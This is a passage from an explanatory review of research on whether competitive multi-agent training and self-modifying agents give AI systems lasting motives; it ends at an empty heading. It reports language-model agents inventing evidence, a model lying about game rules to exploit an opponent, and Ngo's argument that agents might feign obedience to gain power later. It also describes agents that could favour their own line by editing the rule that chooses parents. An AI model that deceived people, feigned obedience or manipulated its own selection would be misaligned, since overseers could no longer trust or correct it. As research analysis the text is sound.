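Step 4 uses separate averages for the two sides of a game because they are rarely equal. Suppose the side that moves first in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the other side averages −0.4. A win then earns the first side a credit of 0.6 and the second side 1.4. When Liu and colleagues left out the separate averages, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

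Many systems also store old versions of the model and draw opponents from the store. A learner that plays only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it could learn paper to beat its own rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version would beat the one before it, but the learner would end up back at its first strategy. No fixed choice would come out ahead against a store that held all three strategies in equal numbers. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) took some opponents from such a store and used the current model for the rest. The stored versions took up little space because they trained and saved only a small add-on to the model's parameters.

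### What the loop restores and what it leaves out

In self-play, a model's score depends on rivals that are also learning, so the model must keep improving to hold the same score. Liu and colleagues compared a model trained by self-play with one trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games against it at step 16 of training and 62.5 per cent at step 384. The self-play model, tested against its own version from 16 steps earlier, won 52.3 per cent at the start and 50.9 per cent at the end. A steady win rate near 50 per cent is consistent with both sides improving at a similar pace. It could also mean that the model had stopped learning, but its scores on mathematics problems rose over the same training.

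Self-play lacks reproduction. The newest version of the model keeps training whether it won or lost its last game, and the stored versions neither learn nor multiply, so there are no competing lineages to crowd each other out. In Ray's Tierra, any trait that helped a program leave copies could spread, but a model in self-play gains nothing from surviving beyond the end of a game. Its reward function also stays fixed, because the engineers chose the game and the game's rules determine the score.

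Status can play little part in most of these games, because each two-player match starts with no record of who won the last one. Longer games with repeated rounds keep some record of earlier results, and games with more players make alliances possible.

### Zero-sum, mixed-motive and team rewards

The kind of rivalry also depends on how the players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game the rewards add up to zero, so two players have nothing to gain by cooperating. With three players, two can cooperate against the third. Players on a team receive the same reward, which removes conflict within the team but not between teams. In a mixed-motive game the players can all gain by cooperating, but each may gain more at the others' expense.

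The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game. In one version, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each gets 2 less than if both had cooperated.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built games in which cooperation and conflict developed over many moves. In the game Gathering, two agents collected apples worth 1 point each, and the apples grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a while but earned no points. Each agent had its own small neural network and learned only from its own rewards.

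After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often when apples were scarce and a hit agent stayed out for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. To see why, suppose two hits take five steps and keep a rival out for 50. If one apple appears every five steps and the agents share them equally, an attacker gives up at most half an apple and gains five extra. If there are more apples than both agents can collect, the attack only wastes five steps.

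Leibo and colleagues also built Wolfpack, in which two wolves chased a prey and both received a reward if they were close together at the capture. Larger rewards for joint captures led to more of them. The same learning method produced aggression or cooperation in the two games, depending on which brought more reward. Gathering shows that scarcity and a useful weapon are enough for aggression without any evolved motive. But an agent that left the game came back with its network intact, so the agents were competing for apples, not for places for their descendants. The firing rates look like a strategy rather than a drive to fight. To find such a drive, an experimenter would have to move an agent from scarcity to plenty and see whether it kept firing after firing stopped increasing its reward.

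### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is probably the clearest example of an arms race in a learning system. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation period, every hider received 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could lock objects in place but received no direct reward for touching them.

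At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and about ten million games later the hiders learned to take the ramps away and lock them. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers discovered they could stand on a box and "surf" it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

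All the agents ran on one shared set of parameters, so a single network learned both to hide and to seek. Separate networks went through the same six stages more slowly. Shared rewards also produced a division of labour. Hiders often carried different boxes to the building site. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

Baker and colleagues then gave the trained network five new tasks in the same simulated world. It learned three of them slightly better than a network with no previous training or one trained to explore. It did worse than the exploring network at counting hidden objects, and it learned to build a shelter more slowly than the untrained one, even though hiders had built shelters in the game. The researchers suspected that its skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to reuse easily. The tests measured skill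 rather than motive, but they give reason to doubt that what an agent learns in a contest will automatically carry over to other settings.

### Bluffing in poker and talking in Diplomacy

Kuhn poker, the poker game in SPIRAL, is small enough to show how self-play creates bluffing. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and either may then bet one more chip. If a player holding the queen faces a bet, calling costs one chip and wins the three already on the table if the other player has the jack. Calling is therefore profitable on average if more than a quarter of such bets are bluffs.

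A player who always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time is bluffing in a quarter of all bets. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent should start calling with the queen, which makes bluffs fail, and if the player bluffs less often, the opponent should fold, which makes them succeed. In self-play, the same model does both the bluffing and the calling, and a change in one puts pressure on the other, although play may cycle around this balance instead of settling on it. Pluribus learned to bluff in a much larger game through the same kind of pressure.

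Diplomacy comes closer to social life. Its seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so alliances and betrayals decide many games. Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in 2022, but self-play produced only part of its behaviour. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that Cicero learned from human games how dialogue relates to moves, while a separate model, trained by reinforcement learning without dialogue, chose the moves. The two parts were linked only by a representation of the intended moves, so reinforcement learning did not directly control what Cicero wrote to other players. The wording of a persuasive message would come mainly from what Cicero learned from human players, while a later betrayal could come from the model that chose moves. Cicero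 is weak evidence that competition alone teaches a machine to make alliances, because its developers started with a large record of people making them.

### Lies told to teammates

Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, without data from human games, to play a version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks while one imposter, whose identity they don't know, tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject someone.

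Winning or losing is weak evidence of whether a particular sentence helped, so Sarkar and colleagues also rewarded the crewmates for persuasion. Before and after every message, they asked each living crewmate whom it would vote for and added up the probabilities given to the real imposter. Suppose three crewmates give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 afterwards. The total rises from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.6. For an imposter, the sign is reversed. Each side then trained against earlier versions of the other.

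The trained crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on game results. They accused suspects directly and cited evidence, which they sometimes invented. The imposters learned to respond by accusing someone else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. After several rounds of this training, crewmates still won between 51 and 56 per cent of games.

The crewmates lied to their own teammates, so rivalry alone does not easily explain their deception. Training rewarded them for convincing others of a true conclusion, even if the evidence they gave was false. Even untrained imposters made some counter-accusations when they faced strong crewmates, probably by imitating earlier messages in the discussion, so competition seems to have strengthened this behaviour rather than created it. Sarkar and colleagues warned that the crewmates' untruthfulness could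 be dangerous outside the game, but did not report testing whether it continued there.

Early versions of the training also produced something like a coalition. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stayed silent during discussions and voted out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's parameters fixed, so the others could not rely on a private convention.

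### Training cooperative models to be greedy

Hidden roles and zero-sum scoring reward deception by design. Piche and colleagues instead chose games in which two players could both do well. In one, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then propose how many coins to take. They see each other's hands and proposals before the next round.

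If both players always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points per round. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50, since each has the winning hand half the time. Models from several families learned to play greedily in this game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and another bargaining game when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for individual reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models scored higher before training than after it.

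| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two models trained on own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two models trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward model against own-reward model | 17.5 | 50.6 |

The first two rows repeat the earlier Hawk-Dove result in a language model. The last row shows the drawback of summed rewards. The cooperative model did not protect itself from a greedy one.

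In self-play, the greedy models usually told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. Lying appeared in a separate experiment, where Piche and colleagues trained a small model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters stayed fixed. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, so it deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. As in the Hawk-Dove example with fixed opponents, the small model could exploit its opponent without limit because the opponent could not learn.

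Piche and colleagues did find a way to train models that cooperated without being easy victims. Call an action's advantage the amount by which it did better than expected, and write $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ for the learner's advantage and its partner's at time $t$. Their method, Advantage Alignment, replaces $A^1_t$ in the update with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\gamma$ gives less weight to older events. Set both to 1, and suppose that grabbing some coins has an advantage of 2 for the learner and −5 for its partner. If the learner has done 1 point better than expected so far, the total is 2 − 5 = −3, and training discourages the grab. If it has done 1 point worse, the total is 2 + 5 = 7, and training encourages it. The learner therefore comes to repay good treatment and punish bad treatment. A selfish model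 that trained against the finished player learned to cooperate with it, because nothing else paid better. But two of the eight runs still ended in greed, and without the extra term every run did, even with a store of past opponents.

The choice of opponents can matter more in other settings. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained only against one other learner ended up defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while agents that also met a varied pool of simple opponents learned to cooperate. The varied pool forced agents to work out during a game whom they were facing and adapt to that opponent. This left them open to extortion, in which one player takes a larger share by exploiting the other's willingness to adapt. When two agents tried to extort each other, the pressure moved both towards cooperation.

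Results are less encouraging when models bargain in free text. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training either the buyer or the seller for its own gain made it a stronger bargainer but less honest, even though deception was not specifically rewarded. When one model trained in both roles, play became one-sided and total gains fell below those of the untrained model. Selfish play can also occur without competitive training. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent language models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas. Experimenters therefore have to measure a model's behavior before training, as Piche and colleagues did, to tell how much of its selfishness came from the training.

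*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) gives a reason to expect such training to matter. It argues that the usual training of chatbots makes them cooperate as an assistant does, but does not make them sensitive to consequences inside a simulated society. On this view, a payoff written in a prompt is a real stake only if it lasts and limits what the agent can do later. Piche and colleagues' models did become sensitive to payoffs, at least in the games they were trained on.

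### Does anything carry over?

Competitive self-play can improve abilities outside the game. In SPIRAL, training on the three games raised one model's average on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although the games contained none of the test material. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7. Working through cases one by one appeared in around 70 per cent of both games and mathematics solutions, but calculating expected values carried over much less, from 78 per cent of games to 28 per cent of mathematics solutions. A later system, *Stratagem* (2026), also did best on six of nine tests when trained on several games rather than one.

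Deceptive skill might also transfer between games, but the improvement Liu and colleagues found probably came mostly from better reasoning and rule-following. They tested their models against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Truth and Deception, a game absent from the training. The original model won 49.6 per cent of games, a model trained only on negotiation won 82.8 per cent, and a model trained only on noughts and crosses won 79.9 per cent. Noughts and crosses involves no hidden information or communication, so training on it is unlikely to have taught the model to deceive people.

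*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) provides a closer test, using games with a hidden minority. A trained model's improvement at detecting deception carried over to a new opponent, but its improvement at deceiving did not. When it played for the majority, which tries to detect the hidden player, its win rate rose from 44.4 to 61.1 per cent against Gemma-3-27B and from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training. When it played as the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen.

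Training for longer made the model more specialised. Its win rate rose from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent in the training games but fell from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent in other games, and its remarks became more formulaic. This looks much more like a strategy fitted to particular opponents than a general talent for deceit. But win rates don't measure how willing the model was to deceive, because a model that tried to deceive Qwen and failed would have the same score as one that hardly tried.

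The best evidence that a social disposition learned in one game can carry over to another setting comes from training for cooperation. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on the Red-Black Game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma between groups. The model was then placed, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. A hundred copies of the trained model and a hundred of the original received the same instructions to exploit others. The trained copies completed 91.5 per cent of trades and the originals 21.6 per cent.

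*You Only Align Once* treats this as a disposition, partly because the trained agents' stated identity shifted towards cooperation. That shift was tiny, 0.046 from a starting point of −0.8, so the trading behaviour is much stronger evidence. It persisted in a new environment and despite contrary instructions, as one would expect of something more lasting than a strategy. If cooperation can carry over like this, exploitation might too, but confirming that would require the same test on a model trained to exploit.

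An experiment testing for a drive for rank would need to put a competitively trained model in a setting where beating others gains it nothing, and measure whether it still tries. It would also need a comparison model with the same abilities but no competitive training. Baker and colleagues' new tasks, SPIRAL's reasoning tests and the hidden-role win rates all measure ability rather than this drive. There is therefore little evidence either way on whether competitive training leaves a lasting motive.

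### How much do frontier models compete in training?

These experiments are relevant to the most capable commercial models only if developers train those models in a similar way. Piche and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern AI agents learn from a single-agent perspective that treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. DeepSeek's group-relative method and the programming tasks from Claude's training that Anthropic used to study reward hacking both fit this description, since neither involves an opponent.

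Those accounts cover only part of what the two companies do, so they don't rule out competitive training elsewhere. Researchers are also developing methods for teams of models that work together. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites several of these methods alongside SPIRAL. It is still unclear whether frontier developers mainly train their models alone, in cooperating teams or against rivals.

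Models trained alone can still end up competing. Piche and colleagues mention automated crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some of the sites offline. Each crawler did its own task without allowing for the others, so none needed a competitive drive for this to happen.

### Ngo's argument about motives

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described how multi-agent training could create dangerous motives. He imagined agents that spend a very long time in a rich simulated world, competing and cooperating for something like virtual food. To get it, they might learn to reason about physics, communicate and form coalitions. The designers would care about those general skills, not the food, and would later train the agents briefly on real work.

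Gathering resources and building coalitions would help the agents in almost every situation they met in the simulation. Ngo argued that these behaviours might therefore become core motives, much as human drives come from a long evolutionary past. If developers then trained such an agent to run a company without hoarding resources for itself, it could lose its old motive, or it could work out that pretending to obey is the best way to gain power later. Ngo thought pretence was more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while losing the motive would mean undoing something that training had reinforced for a very long time.

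Ngo suggested introducing human instructions into the simulated world early, giving agents large rewards for following them, and making many of the instructions conflict with the agents' other motives. A commenter objected that agents might learn to obey only as a means of gaining resources. Ngo replied that the timing could matter, since obedience training might begin a fifth of the way through training instead of at the end.

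Ngo's argument has two conditions, neither of which involves reproduction or an evolved reward function: a motive must be rewarded across many different situations, and training must last long enough to make that motive hard to remove. The game experiments fall well short of both. SPIRAL used three small games and 400 training steps, and the hidden-role model got worse at other games as its training continued. Language models are also trained in the opposite order to the one Ngo described. They learn from human text first and play games afterwards, if at all, so their motives at the start of a competition are more likely to come from human writing than from earlier contests. A developer who began with years of simulated rivalry in varied worlds would be much closer to the case that worried Ngo.

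## Population-based training and the evolution of reward functions

In self-play, a model competes against rivals, but winning a game does not cause it to be copied, and the reward function stays as the engineers wrote it. Population-based training replaces unsuccessful models with copies of successful ones, and in a few experiments the rewards have evolved too.

### Copying the stronger model

Every training run depends on settings that gradient descent does not choose, such as the size of each step. Engineers usually look for good values by trial and error. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let the trials borrow from one another while they were still running:

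1. The program starts a population of models, each with its own random parameters and settings.
2. All the models train in parallel by gradient descent.
3. At intervals, the program scores each model on the task. A game-playing agent gets its average over its last ten games.
4. If a model is in the bottom 20 per cent, the program overwrites its parameters and settings with those of a model drawn at random from the top 20 per cent.
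5. The program multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random.
6. Training continues from there, and at the end the engineers keep the best model.

Step 5 lets settings change during training. A step size of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008, and three increases in a row would take it to about 0.0017. The populations had between 10 and 80 members. On a set of tasks in a 3D world, the best agent averaged 106 per cent of the human score, compared with 93 per cent in an equally large population without copying. On four Atari games, the figures were 181 and 147 per cent.

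This process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The models vary, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies resemble their parents. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees of their populations. Unlike biological offspring, a copy inherits everything its parent has learned.

Population-based training is also a form of population competition, because a model keeps its place only by outscoring others. But each model does the task separately, and nothing it does can change another's score. If four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70, the one at 40 can escape replacement only by getting better at the task, because it cannot lower the others' scores and an ally could not raise its own. Copying and discarding models therefore does not by itself create the conditions for bluffing or coalitions.

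Population-based training could still spread other bad habits. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the method's success to lucky discoveries by individual agents, which copying soon passes to many others. A trick for fooling the scoring program would spread in the same way.

In one of their experiments, each member of the population contained two rival networks, one that made images and one that tried to tell those images from real ones. The program always copied the two together, so neither could multiply at the other's expense.

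### When the population is also the opposition

DeepMind soon applied the method to a game in which agents in the population played against each other. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, and a player can tag an opponent to send it back to its base. Each game used a new map and a new selection of players from the population.

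An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result after five minutes gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards, set by a table of 13 numbers, one for each kind of event that earned or lost points in the game, such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to collect these rewards, while a slower evolutionary process changed the numbers according to which agents won.

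To compare two agents, the program gave each a skill rating $\psi$ based on its results, as chess federations do, and estimated the chance that two copies of agent $i$ would beat two copies of agent $j$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2(\psi_i - \psi_j)/400}}.$$

An agent rated 50 points below its rival would have an estimated 36 per cent chance of winning. If this estimate fell below a set threshold, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's parameters, settings and table of rewards. Each inherited number then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth.

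The rewards changed over 450,000 games of training. Early on, the agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team both doubled. The agents also spent more time defending their base. They eventually beat strong human players, and two professional games testers who practised against them for twelve hours won only a quarter of their games on new maps.

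This setup is much closer to natural evolution than self-play or the original population-based training, because the score depends on rivals, winners are copied and the reward function changes. Competition also strengthened something like a taste for tagging opponents. But the researchers had listed the 13 events in advance, so evolution could change the size of an agent's reward for tagging but couldn't add a reward for rank. Agents also had little use for a reputation, because the program drew new players for every game.

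Selection also favoured teamwork, since agents were judged by whether their team won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions a survey in which the agents were rated more collaborative than the human participants. Floreano and colleagues' robots likewise signalled helpfully when selection acted on whole colonies.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league with three kinds of agent. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main agents played themselves and a pool of past players. Main exploiters played only against main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole pool. When an exploiter won often enough, a copy of it was added to the pool. A main exploiter was then reset. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that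 exploiters restarted from an agent trained by supervised learning, which kept the league varied.

Engineers designed the league to produce an arms race, but it worked differently from one in nature. An animal that finds a weakness in its rivals has more offspring, whereas a successful main exploiter left one frozen copy and was reset. The engineers also decided which agents would specialize in attack. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source project that trained a league for 57 days and about 25.7 million matches, reports that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with its main agent, so they may have put less pressure on it than their name suggests.

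### Why a reward function resembles a drive

Capture the Flag most resembles animal evolution in its table of rewards, because evolution also shaped what animals find rewarding and left the rest to learning. Selecting among reward functions determines what an agent will seek before the agent learns how to get it.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this into mathematical form. They separated reward, which guides an agent's learning, from fitness, which measures how well its life went. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

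$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_E\big[F(h)\big],$$

where $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function $r$ in environment $E$, and $F$ is fitness. The formula does not require $r^*$ to look anything like $F$.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water gave it no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalized thirst. In the best of them, a hungry agent got a reward of −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. The size of this 0.04 difference mattered because agents penalized too heavily for thirst kept drinking and ate too little.

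The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes, so the agent practised for 10,000 steps without food, then ate efficiently as soon as food appeared.

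This agent has a drive in the sense used here, because it opened boxes even though doing so had never brought it food. A strategy for getting food would not explain that behavior. A desire for rank could evolve in the same way if rank makes offspring easier to have, even if rank, like water in the first experiment, does not itself count toward fitness.

Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward on their list instead of evolving them, so their experiments do not show that evolution would find such rewards. Niekum (2010) used an evolutionary search in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* and presented it as an efficient way to find rewards that help an agent learn. But each of Singh and colleagues' agents was alone in its environment, so their drives could not be social.

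### Evolving a concern for others

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved reward functions in a population of 50 agents that played two apple-collecting games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks too quickly ends up with none. Agents could also tag each other, in which case the tagger lost 1 point and the tagged agent lost 50.

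An agent's total reward had two parts:

$$r_i = r_i^{E} + u_i(f_i).$$

The first part of the reward, $r_i^E$, came from the game. The second came from a tiny neural network, whose input $f_i$ described how well each of the five players was doing. In the more successful version, this input was each player's recent rewards, with older rewards fading so that an apple counted for about half as much after 27 steps. The network could make other players' success increase an agent's reward, reduce it or have no effect. Reinforcement learning trained the agent's behaviour, while evolution copied and mutated the reward networks.

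Wang and colleagues varied who met whom and what counted as success for a reward network.

| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | about 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent, scored on that agent's return | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | cooperators with cooperators | no better than random matching |
| One per agent, scored on that agent's return | cooperators with cooperators | very high in both games |
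| One shared by the group, scored on the group's return | random | equally high in both games |

Suppose one agent is rewarded enough for the others' success that it cleans, and it collects 10 apples while its four companions collect 25 each. If evolution scores each reward network on its own agent's apples, the cleaner's network ranks last and is eliminated. If evolution instead scores a shared network on the whole group's apples, that network scores 110, while one that leads no agent to clean scores zero. Another solution is to match cooperators with each other, so that the cleaner's companions also clean.

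Both arrangements favoured cooperative motives, even though evolution was selecting among competing reward functions. Evolution can therefore change what agents want without making them selfish. In Cleanup, the researchers interpreted the shared network as simply making other agents' rewards enjoyable, which is very close to what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. The Harvest network was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too many apples.

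The first two rows of the table show that competition to be copied can also make motives worse. Without special matching or group scoring, individual selection produced mostly selfish reward functions. In Harvest, agents with individual networks also tagged one another more than agents with shared networks based on recent rewards. Whether motives improved or worsened here depended on how the experimenters organised the competition.

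The experiment also made cooperation easier than it would be in a real society. Every agent knew exactly how well the others were doing, and the matching program measured cooperativeness directly, so no agent could gain by pretending to be kind. Wang and colleagues suggest adding deception in later work, which would be a much harder test of whether a shared concern for others can survive.

### Agents that edit their own code

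Capture the Flag and AlphaStar are several years old, although *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats AlphaStar as a significant milestone. It is unclear whether developers of today's largest models use population-based training. The method gave consistent improvements only with 20 or more models, and training 20 frontier models at once would be extremely expensive. A cheaper approach keeps the language model unchanged and evolves the program around it.

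In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed parameters and a small Python program that gave it tools. In each round, their system picked a parent agent from an archive. The parent studied records of its own failures, proposed an improvement and added it to a copy of its code. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks. It discarded agents that no longer ran or could no longer edit code, and kept all the others, including those that did worse than their parents.

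Agents with high scores were more likely to be chosen as parents, but agents that already had many children were less likely to be chosen. If an agent's chance of being chosen were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children, an agent with a score of 50 per cent and four children would be chosen a third as often as a childless agent with a score of 30 per cent. This selection rule keeps the archive branching. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

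After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could worsen misalignment over the generations.

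Later systems have changed how agents pass on improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lines attempted the same task, to find features worth inheriting. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Some agents added a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance, and these changes still helped when the researchers moved them to a different kind of task. One task was designing reward functions for robots, so the agents were also learning to choose other machines' training goals.

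### Open evolution or breeding?

These systems can look like the beginning of open evolution. Agents descend from earlier agents with variation, and their lines branch. Nobody specifies in advance what the agents will invent, and a line continues only if its agents keep the ability to modify code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls *Hyperagents* and an earlier program, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended systems" because even their method of self-improvement can change.

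They also look a lot like breeding, because people choose what counts as success. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores and on models with fixed parameters. Its creators contrast its single objective with "true open-ended processes", in which the tasks would evolve too. In *Hyperagents*, the evaluation was also fixed, as was the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded improvement.

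Breeding better describes what these systems do now. Their agents take the tests separately, as in the original version of population-based training, so they gain nothing from status or from deceiving a rival. The archive also keeps growing, so one agent's success doesn't push another out. Like dog breeders, the researchers decide which traits lead to offspring, though they can't foresee every way an agent might get a high score.

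That could change if agents gained control over the rule that chooses parents. *Hyperagents* includes a preliminary experiment in which the system tried to improve this rule. The researchers wanted better agents, but an agent that can edit the rule could leave more descendants by favouring its own line than by writing better code. Selection would then reward agents for getting themselves copied, regardless of their test scores.

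## Experiments in which language-model agents adapt under competition

The self-rewriting coding agents took their tests alone and competed only over which of them would be copied. Since 2024, researchers have also put language-model agents into simulated markets, auctions and exchanges to see how competition changes their behaviour. The experiments differ in what varies between agents, what carries over from one round to the next, and whether one agent can affect another's results. Researchers use "evolution" for processes ranging from bankruptcy and replacement to a single agent revising its own instructions.

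### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, designed a small market that meets Lewontin's conditions. Its 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem: multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

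Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The program created the new agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt with some variation.

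A third, neutral condition involved no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and randomly picked the parents of their replacements. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

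The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An agent that was right 37 per cent of the time lost an average of 215 units a round under fines, and one that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 under the token charge. Agents facing fines could break even by reaching 80 per cent accuracy, and the prompts that spread contained instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Under the token charge, an agent could break even by cutting its output to 100 tokens, and the prompts that spread contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Without written working, the model got most of the sums wrong. The average agent in this market was still losing 60 units in the last round. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

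The neutral condition is useful because repeatedly rewriting a prompt can push it in one direction even without selection. Accuracy in that condition rose by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Some of the 57-point rise under fines may therefore come from the rewriting, although final accuracy was significantly higher under fines than in the neutral condition. The collapse under the token charge is stronger evidence of selection because it went against any tendency toward more elaborate prompts.

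Nobody told the agents the payment rule or whether their answers were right, and they remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they could not have been scheming. They evolved to give low-effort, useless answers. Pilgrim and colleagues note that this resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks warned about, except that no agent was pursuing its own interest. The trait wasn't a social motive either, since the agents could not talk, trade or undercut one another. As in the original form of population-based training, rivals mattered only when the program selected which agents to copy.

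The result does show that a market can change a trait that has no price. Across all 1,751 prompts, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. This link was easy to foresee because researchers already knew that language models calculate better when they write out the steps. Pilgrim and colleagues chose it for that reason, and they expect other such links to be harder to anticipate.

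### Gifts to strangers

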